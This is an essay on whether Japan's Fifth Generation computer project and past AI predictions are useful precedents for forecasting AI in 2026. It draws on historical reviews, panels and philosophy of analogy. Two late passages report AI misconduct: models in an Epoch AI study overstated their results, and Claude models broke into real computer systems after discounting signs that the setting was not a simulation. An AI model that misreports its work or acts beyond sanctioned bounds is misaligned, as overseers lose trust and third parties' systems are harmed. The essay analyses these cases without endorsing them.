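Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He pointed out that AI researchers had made nearly the same claims 25 years earlier. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, had written that there were already machines that think, learn and create. Weizenbaum observed that by their standards the Japanese had little left to do. He thought the prospects for anything like full success were very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings. He expected the Japanese to build impressive machines within ten years, but "nothing radically in advance of American designs".

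This is hard to fault as a ten-year forecast. The precedent of 1958 contributed to it by showing that leading people in the field had used words such as "think" for programs that did very little, which was a good reason to ask what the Japanese planners meant by such words.

History gave no reason to believe that the goal would never be reached. Weizenbaum did believe this, and called the ambition to match the whole range of the human mind as absurd as it had been in 1958, but his reason was philosophical. He thought that people cannot put everything they know into words, so nobody could write all of it into a computer. That argument would apply in any decade, and it has held up much worse than his forecast, because machines have since learned a great deal that nobody wrote down for them as rules.

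The magazine printed an exchange between Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum in December. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mocked the review, said the robot companion for old people in their book was an obvious joke, and did not answer the point about 1958. Weizenbaum replied that such machines could and would exist, whether or not the passage was a joke, and that this depressed him. His doubts about whether the technology would work were only part of his criticism, and he objected mainly to the world the book recommended.

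John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, reviewed the same book for the magazine Reason in April 1984, and Haddad (1984), in *fifth generation*, forwarded the review to an online discussion group. McCarthy considered building parallel machines for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that it would succeed. He was much more doubtful that the project could reach its larger goal, getting computers to process knowledge intelligently, within ten years, because that needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, and learned that no one was.

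This is the most accurate judgment of the project from those years, and it rests mainly on the visit. McCarthy did use history when he discussed what America should do. Feigenbaum and McCorduck took the moon landing as a model of scale, but McCarthy thought an Apollo-style project would be a disaster for AI. The Apollo managers could plan the project through to the end before they began, so they could safely cut whatever didn't serve the plan, but nobody knew which AI research would matter. Because McCarthy explained why the Apollo approach had worked, a reader could check whether the same reason applied to AI. He also mentioned a second precedent, but said only that in 1960 the government had refused to support the approach on which the integrated circuits of his day were based.

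### The panel of 1984

At the American AI association's meeting in Austin in 1984, a panel discussed whether the field was heading for trouble. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired, sketched a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its vehicles fail to roll, the Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, every startup fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Some people, he said, called this the "AI Winter". The panel made the term known, then, but didn't coin it. (Marvin Minsky often shares the credit for the warning, but he doesn't speak in the transcript.)

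McDermott thought this scenario, and even a milder version of it, unlikely. Most of the panel agreed and cited precedents. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State rejected a comparison with the collapse of machine translation research in the 1960s, arguing that translation had rested on too few ideas and that AI now had more substance. He thought biotechnology was a better comparison, because its companies had survived wild claims and returned to solid research, and he predicted an "AI dusk". Ron Ohlander of DARPA drew on his three years at a naval procurement office, where nearly every computing project had run into trouble but the government had kept buying because of a few key successes. He expected a shakeout among companies and steady or rising government funding.

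John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon didn't see why disappointed customers would abandon AI when they might instead become better informed about it.

Roger Schank's answer came from watching companies rather than from history. Large firms were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. He expected that when those groups failed to deliver, company presidents would complain to people far above DARPA, and research would suffer along with the products. He also drew on a conversation from ten years earlier, when a colleague told him he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them."

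Audience members also offered precedents. One mentioned airships, which never became a major business, and television, which took decades to become one. A mathematician recalled the 1960s, when universities first couldn't produce enough PhDs in mathematics and then produced far too many, and said that most high-technology fields go through the same thing. He told the younger people in the room that the field of AI would survive, but that many of them might not survive in it. He was closer to the truth than most of the panel, although he knew less about AI than any of them. His precedent was also the only one drawn from several fields.

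The most revealing exchange was about speech recognition. Someone said that DARPA had funded a large programme on it in the early 1970s, then cut the field back severely because people thought the programme had failed, and asked what would be different this time. Ohlander blamed politics and newer interests for what had happened to the programme. He put the chances of a repeat at "nil" because the agency now supported AI strongly, with the enthusiastic backing of its head, Robert Cooper. Cooper left in 1985, and Schwartz's cuts began two years later.

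In the same year, Gaines cited the same speech programme as an encouraging case, because its researchers had comfortably met their target of recognising connected speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with less than 10% error. Both accounts can be true, since the researchers met their target but still lost their funding. The case gives reason for optimism about meeting technical targets and pessimism about keeping funding.

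### Right and wrong reasons

Gaines is the most instructive observer of the period because he asked outright whether AI was repeating its past, having been oversold in the 1960s and suffered a backlash in the 1970s. He then compared each of the 27 or so technical projects in the Japanese plan with the best existing systems. The plan called for a translation program with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, and a typewriter that would take dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. He judged the targets "eminently reasonable". In his history of AI, the overselling and disenchantment were over and the 1980s were the decade of commercial success, so he treated the lesson as one the field had already learned.

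That verdict didn't hold up, since ICOT never built the speech system. But the project did run into two problems he had raised. He said the main area of weakness was getting knowledge from human specialists into a form that machines could use. He also noticed that nobody had said what people would do with the new computers. He found both problems by going through the plan item by item, and nothing in his scheme of generations pointed to either.

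The linguist Unger (1987) reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* from a different starting point, the Japanese writing system. It uses thousands of characters, which made typing slow, and part of the project's appeal was that people would be able to speak to a computer or write to it by hand. Unger devoted a good part of the book to the practical difficulties of such a large character set, and a reviewer for the Mainichi Daily News described his target as the illusion that enough computing power could overcome the script's handicaps.

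Unger was right that the Fifth Generation project would not solve the problem, and he didn't need the history of AI to see that. But if the reviewer reported him correctly, he was wrong that computers couldn't solve it. Ordinary word processors, of a kind Toshiba had sold since the late 1970s, solved it. The user types the sound of a word on a normal keyboard, and the software offers the matching characters. Gaines missed this too, writing in 1984 that none of the keyboard methods was good enough for routine use.

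### What the boom was about

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts that people were promising the same thing in 1983 as in 1958, as a comparison between the two years assumes. He read histories of the field and tracked down old predictions for a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust new ones. He concluded that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow expert systems that companies could sell, not human-level AI (HLMI), which he defines loosely enough to include "something like it".

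Companies did find valuable uses for expert systems in the 1980s. A standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes estimates that R1, which worked out the parts for customers' computer orders, was saving its owner 40 million dollars a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984, however, this success was still mostly a hope. When someone in Austin asked for successful systems other than R1, John McDermott, who had built R1, could name several but could not say how much money any of them saved.

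Muehlhauser's evidence about what people expected is more indirect. A writer for Fortune opened a 1982 article by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but spent the rest of it on how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but added that they had no special claim to intelligence. A collection of published AI forecasts includes only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate the growth of computing power until it matches estimates for the brain, and they have little to do with expert systems.

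Three is a small number, but the people who assembled the collection could easily have missed others, and Muehlhauser himself warns that it may be heavily biased. On the other side, the Japanese planners wrote of systems whose intelligence would approach a human being's, and DARPA's programme had similar aims. Probably the speeches were often about human-level AI, while most private money went to expert systems. If so, Weizenbaum's precedent applied well to what the planners had published but poorly to what companies such as DuPont were buying. A company that wanted to know whether an expert system would pay for itself could have learned little from what Simon and Newell said in 1958.

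### Who really saw it coming

Garvey reports that after the project ended, many people in American computing "rewrote history to claim they had always seen" it as an empty threat. They may have believed this because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in experiments published in 1975.

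He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. People who weren't told the outcome put a British victory at about 34%. Those who read an added sentence saying the British had won put it at about 57%. When the added sentence said the Gurkhas had won, the estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from about 21% to 38%. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the instruction made little difference.

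With Ruth Beyth, he also tested whether people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When the researchers later asked them to recall their estimates, most overstated the odds they had given to events they believed had happened.

So people's recollections in 1993 of their views in 1983 are poor evidence, and much weaker than what they printed in 1983. Some doubts did appear in print. Bolter (1984) thought AI was still years and perhaps decades away from fulfilling its economic and military promise, and expected a long wait before a home computer could reliably summarise a copy of the New York Times.

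Even a printed record can mislead, because later writers choose which parts to repeat. The AI winter Drew McDermott described in 1984 is famous because something like it happened. When Muehlhauser quotes the opening of the panel, he leaves out the sentence in which McDermott called the scenario unlikely, so a reader comes away thinking that the experts of 1984 saw the winter coming. They had imagined it in some detail, but most of those on the panel didn't expect it.

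### Telling a good precedent from a bad one in 1983

The project disappointed people, so anyone who dismissed all of it in 1983 looks wise now. But a general rule of distrusting AI researchers would have worked in this case and done badly in others. Gaines mentions the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s and had decided by 1962 that its quality would never approach that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. His prediction came from hard experience and looked right for about half a century, but it no longer does.

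A better test of a forecaster is whether they could tell which parts of the project would work and which wouldn't. McCarthy could, and Weizenbaum could more roughly. Both relied on their knowledge of the subject rather than on history, and McCarthy also went to Tokyo and asked. At best, history helped people decide what to examine, as when the example of 1958 led Weizenbaum to ask what the word "understanding" was supposed to cover.

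People could have found the fault in the bad uses of history at the time by asking what had caused the earlier result and whether that cause was present again. MITI's successes had depended on having a known product to improve, and the Fifth Generation project had none. The speech programme had lost its funding when its patrons turned to other things, and AI in 1984 still depended on a few patrons. When Ohlander was asked about this, he offered the reassurance that the current patron was keen.

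## Does the project resemble today's AI in the ways that matter?

The Fifth Generation project and AI at the end of 2026 have obvious similarities. In both cases people set out to build machines that reason, used large numbers of processors at once, and talked of a race between the United States and an Asian rival. Differences are just as easy to find. Philosophers who study analogy have explained why lists of similarities and differences do little to show whether two cases are alike in the ways that matter, and what a forecaster should look for instead.

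### When a likeness supports a prediction

Counting shared properties is the simplest way to judge whether the project resembles today's AI, but the result depends on how one counts. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is about a nine-in-ten chance that they will agree in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that this fails because nobody can say how many properties a thing has. The five models of ICOT's parallel machine, for example, could count as one likeness or five. Whoever makes the comparison also chooses which properties to list, and can choose the ones that support their side.

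Some similarities even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Both places are cold, but cold makes life harder. The argument is therefore stronger for Mars as it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and less like Antarctica.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed a better test in 1966. In the source case, the features that the two cases share must be causally linked to the feature one wants to predict, and the target case must not lack anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha loosened this test in 2010. He requires a clear connection in the source case, which can be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case.

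Nobody has a proof about the Fifth Generation project, and a single case cannot establish a correlation, so a prediction based on the project has to rest on what caused its outcome. A feature that today's AI shares with the project supports a prediction only if it helped cause that outcome and nothing about today's AI would block the same effect.

Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule of this kind can be complete. He thinks each good analogy rests on a particular fact about both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy and which people have to establish by investigating. One of his examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon.

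In 1610 Galileo described bright points that appeared in the dark part of the Moon ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grew and merged with the lit part. Mountaintops on Earth also catch the light before the plains do at sunrise, so Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains. His inference was sound because straight rays of light falling on raised ground produce this pattern in both places, and hardly anything else would. He also calculated that the highest mountain was about four miles high, using the right-angled triangle formed by the ray that first lights a peak, the Moon's radius at the point where that ray grazes the surface, and the line from the Moon's centre to the peak.

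The Moon also has large dark depressions that look like seas, but they are dry. The likeness was real here too, but ground can look dark and smooth from a distance without any water on it. Norton points out that a causal test alone would not have caught the mistake, since water is causally connected with seas. Catching it required finding out whether the Moon had water.

The Fifth Generation project is therefore only as useful a precedent as our explanation of what happened to it. We can infer very little from a past case unless we know what caused its outcome, and once we know the cause, we can look for it directly and the case is only an illustration. Norton remarks that Galileo didn't really need the Earth for his argument, because he could have thought of a person turning their head in a room lit by a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face.

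### Six explanations of the project's fate

The broadest of the many explanations comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that people promise too much of AI because nobody understands intelligence well enough to know which parts of it are hard. The names researchers give their programs make this worse. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later chaired the 1984 panel, complained about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. In Mitchell's account, the Fifth Generation project had the same problem as expert systems, *brittleness*, meaning that the programs worked in the situations their designers had foreseen and failed in others.

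Other people blame hand-written knowledge in particular. *ARPA and SCI*, by the essayist Gwern, reviews Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of America's Strategic Computing Initiative, which also relied on expert systems. Writing the 475 rules of MYCIN, a medical program, had taken twenty person-years in the early 1970s. The initiative's planners wanted systems with 30,000 rules, which at MYCIN's pace would have taken about 1,260 person-years. They assumed that slow computers were holding expert systems back. Fast computers arrived, but expert systems did not improve with them, because the number of combinations to search grew too quickly and nobody found a practical way to write down what a human specialist knows. Even Feigenbaum, who had helped raise the alarm about Japan, conceded that the first generation of expert systems had been narrow and brittle.

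A third explanation is that the project built specialized machines. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes several decades when general-purpose processors improved so fast and predictably that a specialized design soon fell behind. Keeping up cost too much, since a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. ICOT's processors fit this description well, as do the Lisp workstations that American companies such as Symbolics sold at a good profit in the early 1980s.

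Scott Callon, who worked for an investment bank in Tokyo, put more of the blame on the Japanese government. According to *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of his book *Divided Sun*, the companies in the project noticed that ordinary workstations were winning and wanted to move their research to them, but officials preferred to keep to the original plan. Taxpayers and the finance ministry wanted to see "something in metal in return for their yen", as Callon put it, and a workstation's merits were mostly in its software. It also helped diplomatically that the project was far from the market, because it didn't add to American complaints about Japanese exports.

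Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs*, finds a deeper fault in the technology ICOT chose. When many processes send messages to one another, the order in which they arrive depends on unpredictable timing, so nobody can deduce it from the program. Logic alone therefore can't account for everything a parallel computer does. Hewitt was not neutral, since he had designed Planner, an earlier language built on different principles from Prolog. But ICOT's researchers had run into much the same problem when they found that Prolog could not express concurrency.

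Gwern concludes that the Strategic Computing Initiative came too early. Hero of Alexandria could invent a steam engine in antiquity, but nobody could have built a railway with it. The initiative's self-driving vehicle lost the edge of the road when the light changed, and shadows, asphalt patches and glittering pebbles caused it to make mistakes. Cars developed from the same line of research now carry passengers without a driver. Gwern also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought the networks had failed in the 1980s because computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small.

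Anyone can say afterwards that the time wasn't ripe for something, but this explanation is useful in forecasting only if people can test for it beforehand. Gwern suggests asking whether a method keeps improving when it gets more computing power, which expert systems did not do.

Some historians deny that the project failed. In a 2019 article in *Pacific Historical Review*, Garvey describes it as the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. He argues that it planned no commercial products, but that American experts presented it as an economic threat and people later remembered it as a failure. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, adds that American visitors to Japan looked for the goals of American AI research, did not find them, and failed to see that the Japanese had different goals.

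Some assessments of the project support this view. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, credits the project with an important line of research on concurrent logic languages and with training a generation of Japanese researchers. The economists Nakamura and Shibuya concluded that the project had met its main objective and that the research it started could continue without government money. A year later, writing with Odagiri, they still thought the project had spread useful knowledge but doubted that it could be a model for later projects.

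Garvey seems right that ICOT didn't set out to sell anything. But when the project ended, Tech Monitor reported that MITI itself admitted it had missed the goal of developing computers that would solve problems by reasoning as people do, a goal no American had invented.

### What one case can settle

Some of these explanations conflict less than they seem to, because people use "failure" for more than one outcome. Fast ordinary processors explain why nobody bought ICOT's machines, but not why the project never produced computers that could converse, since ICOT's software later ran faster on ordinary computers and still couldn't converse. The reliance on hand-written knowledge explains the lack of conversation but not the lack of sales. Anyone who cites the project as a precedent should say which outcome they expect again.

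Even for a single outcome, one case can't decide between the explanations. Probability theory has a simple rule for how an outcome changes the odds between two explanations, A and B:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the outcome if A is true ÷ probability of the outcome if B is true)

Suppose A is the claim that hand-written knowledge does not scale, and B is the claim that the 1980s were too early for any method. If A is true, ICOT was very unlikely to build a computer that could converse like a person, with, say, a 95% chance of failure. The chance is about the same if B is true, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Someone who believed A in 1981 can still believe it after the project ended, but the failure gives them no further reason to prefer it to B.

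Scientists sometimes generalise from one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that they may do so after a single careful experiment, if they have enough control over their materials and know the background well. A chemist, for example, may need only one pure sample to learn a compound's melting point. The Fifth Generation project lacked such control, because its language, special hardware, state funding and decade all came together, and nobody changed one while holding the others fixed.

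A full list of causes would also be enough. If what a particular buyer will pay for a used car depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then the buyer will pay the same for any car that matches an earlier one on all six. But nobody has such a list for research programmes.

Some neighbouring cases differed from the Japanese one in useful ways. Symbolics, a private company, lost its market to the same workstations, so the wrong bet on hardware didn't require a ministry. Callon still has a point that the ministry was slow to drop its bet. The Strategic Computing Initiative got its faster computers, but its expert systems still didn't scale, so slow hardware can't have been the only problem with rule-based AI. The neural networks of the 1980s learned from examples instead of hand-written rules, but Mitchell notes that they too worked only on fairly simple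 problems. Rule-writing therefore can't be the whole reason AI disappointed people in that decade. Neural networks succeeded later, with more data and faster chips, as one would expect if the 1980s had been too early.

The most likely explanation is that ordinary processors made ICOT's machines obsolete. Its larger ambitions probably failed because they depended on knowledge that people had to write down, and the method that eventually worked was not yet practical. This judgment rests on a handful of cases that are far from independent, since they come from the same years and the American initiative was partly a reaction to the Japanese project.

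### The comparison, cause by cause

The table lists each supposed cause and whether it is present in AI at the end of 2026. The last column gives what to expect of AI if that cause was decisive.

| Supposed cause of the project's fate | Is it present at the end of 2026? | What to expect if it was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Promises outran methods | Partly. AI is very good at tasks with checkable answers and weaker at open-ended ones | The boldest forecasts come true late or not at all, while products that already work stay in use |
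| People had to write the knowledge by hand | Mostly not. Models learn from text and from practice | No repeat of the expert-systems failure, but slower progress where good training material is scarce |
| Special hardware lost to general hardware | Special chips are everywhere, but general processors are not overtaking them | Today's kind of chip keeps its lead as long as today's kind of model does |
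| A government chose the wrong technology and kept to it | Mostly not. Private companies choose and pay, though nearly all have chosen the same technology | One company's mistake does little harm; a mistake they all share does a great deal |
| The time was not ripe | Not for what AI already does; unknown for human-level AI | Aims that fail now succeed later |
| It met its own aims and was no failure | The aims are different, since companies do promise commercial products | No prediction about AI's success, but a warning to check what anyone actually promised |

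The most important difference is how AI gets its knowledge. Companies still pay specialists to write sample answers and grade a model's answers, which is the closest thing today to writing rules for an expert system. But each new rule in the expert system MYCIN covered only one more situation, whereas training on graded answers also improves a model's answers to questions that nobody graded. More computing power and data have kept improving these models, but did not do the same for expert systems.

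When Gwern compared the Fifth Generation project with neural networks, the networks were still weakest at logic and rules, which had been the project's strength. That is no longer true. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fifty unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to a day. It got 49 of the final answers right. In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

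Today's AI also has more than a billion users, whereas ICOT's machines had hardly any outside the project. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year. At $10 billion a quarter, the company takes in the whole cost of the Fifth Generation project, roughly $350 million, in a little over three days.

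The same article put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter at 10.9 billion dollars, more than its revenue. So investors are still paying for a large part of the work, and they could stop, as MITI did. ICOT had no customers to fall back on, whereas a company that has them can raise its prices or train fewer new models. That might hurt shareholders and could slow research considerably, but it would be different from what happened in Tokyo.

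Hardware is the clearest example of a similarity that doesn't imply the same outcome. ICOT had special hardware for AI in 1992, and so do the AI companies of 2026. But ICOT's hardware lost because general processors were improving quickly and its own chips had almost no buyers, and neither is true now. Hooker explains that the rapid, predictable gains in general processors have ended. The graphics chips on which neural networks first succeeded also had a separate mass market, because companies had developed them for video games and films.

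The advantage of graphics chips was also large. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker has a different worry about special chips, and the Japanese precedent fits it better. Engineers now design chips for the calculations that present neural networks need most, so an idea that needs different calculations starts at a disadvantage. Her example is capsule networks, a proposed improvement on the usual networks for recognising images, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the special chips. ICOT built its processors around one programming language, and they were of little use for anything else. If the next big advance in AI needs another kind of calculation, the owners of today's data centres could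 be in ICOT's position, although AI as a whole would not be.

Private funding gives only partial protection against this. In the 1980s one ministry chose logic programming for a whole national project, and when the companies wanted to change direction, they couldn't. Today a company that finds something better can build it, and its competitors will copy it. But nearly all of today's companies have invested in large neural networks, so a limit that applied to all such networks would hurt them all at once, though nobody has found one yet.

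### The best case for the likeness

Mitchell's explanation applies to the present better than the others because it is about people's expectations, not any particular technology. In 2021 she wrote that neural networks were brittle too. They often learn *shortcuts*, statistical patterns in the training data that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason, and then make strange mistakes when the situation changes. She expected the cycle of booms and winters to continue. There has been no winter in the five years since, and AI has done much that looked distant then, but people still criticize neural networks as brittle.

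Some evidence for the resemblance comes from AI research itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method. A forecast that AI will soon take over AI research depends on AI being able to do this kind of open-ended work, and success at well-defined problems is limited evidence that it can. Basing the forecast on such success repeats the step that Mitchell criticises in earlier forecasts, from success at a narrow task to the belief that general intelligence is near.

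AI systems are also still unreliable outside the conditions they were tested in, but the consequences have changed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the models to the internet by mistake. The models discounted the signs that their surroundings were real and carried on.

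This is partly the old problem, since a system met a situation its designers had not planned for and did the wrong thing. But the self-driving vehicle of the 1980s stopped being able to drive when it met unfamiliar shadows, while the Claude models were still fully able to break into computers. A system that stops working would suggest disappointed customers and falling budgets, but one that does the wrong thing capably gives more reason to expect accidents, which may or may not lead to falling budgets. Anyone who predicts an AI winter from the resemblance is using the effects of weak systems to forecast the effects of strong ones.

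*"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) calls the reaction to Japan's 1981 announcement the first AI arms race and compares it with the present one between the United States and China. In both cases a rising Asian economy alarmed Americans, and rivalry led to more spending on AI. The first race brought money to Western programmes in the 1980s, but ICOT would have had the same difficulties with conversation and with fast ordinary chips even without a foreign rival. The precedent therefore supports the prediction that governments will spend more on AI when they fear a rival, and perhaps that they will overestimate the rival, but not the prediction that AI will fail.

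Overestimating a rival should also be harder now. In 1983, Americans had little more than Japan's plan to judge by, whereas anyone can now download China's best open models, which are some months behind the strongest American ones, and test how well they work. People can still exaggerate the value of a few months' lead or what the other side is keeping secret.

None of these similarities is strong enough to support a forecast on its own. The computer scientist Robin Hill wrote that warnings about past hubris are "not proof that current efforts will fail". She thinks they are meant to raise questions about what people presume. Mitchell's explanation raises the question of whether skill at tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks without them, as people presume.

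### Separating what had to happen from what people chose

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, offer a more systematic way to draw such comparisons. They complain that people call AI the new printing press or the new electricity without saying which property of the older technology they mean. Their "diagnostic analogy" compares technologies by the human activity they intervene in (the site), the principle by which they organise their material (the logic), and the technical means they use (the mechanism).

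They then divide a technology's consequences into structural ones, which follow from the mechanism itself, and contingent ones, which depend on what people and institutions do. The printing press let people produce thousands of identical copies of a text, which was a structural consequence. Its role in splitting the Catholic Church was contingent, because it depended on translators putting the Bible into everyday languages and local princes protecting the reformers.

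The three researchers are interested in AI's effects on culture rather than whether it will succeed, but their method can be applied to legal advice, which people have sought from both ICOT's software and today's models. The site is the same, since in both someone has the facts of a case and wants to know how the law applies. The logic differs because ICOT's program HELIC-II deduced conclusions from rules and precedents that people had entered, whereas a language model produces a probable answer from patterns in an enormous amount of text. The mechanism also differs, since HELIC-II matched logical statements on a parallel machine and a language model uses a trained network to predict text piece by piece.

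HELIC-II had a structural limit, which was that it could never go beyond what followed from the statements in it. Its initial need for one of ICOT's machines was contingent, and ICOT itself removed the need for special hardware when it translated its language for ordinary computers. Neither is a reason to expect a language model to fail as a legal adviser, because the model doesn't have the structural limit and people have already made a different choice about hardware. But lawyers and computer scientists also had trouble working together, and that contingent difficulty could easily come back when a law firm buys an AI system today.

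The method also reveals a problem that HELIC-II didn't have. A lawyer could in principle trace HELIC-II's conclusions step by step to the rules and precedents behind them. Qadri and colleagues argue that a language model loses this trail because it blends its sources before it produces any answer. They call the loss structural and think that letting a model search for and cite documents only partly repairs it. They admit that people can dispute where the line between structural and contingent runs, and one might do so here, since a model that quotes a statute and links to it gives the lawyer something to check. The lawyer does have to check, though, because a precedent cited by a language model may not exist, whereas the usual worry with HELIC-II was that nobody had entered the relevant one.

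## Do failed AI predictions of the past discredit today's?

The Fifth Generation project is a single case. People who distrust forecasts of human-level AI usually have a longer record in mind. Researchers have been predicting it since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed so far was wrong. The record is real, although some of its most quoted examples are doubtful. Its implications for today's forecasts are less clear, because even if researchers are unreliable judges of when human-level AI will arrive, that doesn't mean it is any further away.

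### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years: that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it; that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; that one would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. Simon also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he set no date for this larger claim.

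Simon admitted that the evidence was thin. In the extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another played a fairly good game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon and Newell's own program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in formal logic. According to *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022), it proved 38 of the 52 theorems in one chapter of a famous logic textbook, one of them with a shorter proof than the book's.

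Muehlhauser quotes other predictions from these years, several of them by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker.

| Year | Who | What they predicted | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines able to do any work a man can do, within 20 years | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us" in general intelligence within our lifetime | 2016, when Minsky died |
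| 1962 | Good | Machines that design better machines and set off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not, within the century | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994, which put the goal 24 years away instead of 20. But the goal had also become more ambitious, changing from a useful artificial brain to a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.

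Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast. Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. But comparative advantage only means being relatively less bad at something, so a worker can have it even if a machine does everything better. Simon's qualification therefore limits what he predicted about unemployment, but not what he predicted machines could do.

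The most extravagant prediction of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The reporter misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months by itself.

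Minsky's denial is also open to doubt. He later said that around 1970 he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest trace of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. Minsky's 1967 statement is a safer example of his optimism, since it is bold enough and he did write it.

A 1972 survey is better evidence of what the field as a whole believed, because its respondents weren't only the people keen enough to publish a date. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence said when they expected computers to reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The first group's predictions had failed by 1992 and the second group's by 2022, but the third and largest group may still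 be right.

### People who doubted at the time

On a panel in 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a friend's chart that ranked computer scientists by how close they thought computers came to thinking. The friend had put Shannon slightly on the believers' side, but Shannon thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which components performed a function only in groups. He expected such a machine to be very difficult to invent. Neural networks, which now do both tasks, work in much this way, though they run on ordinary digital chips. In 1963 Shannon correctly predicted that imitating nerve cells would produce nothing spectacular in the next decade or two.

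John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, told the same panel that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false". Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

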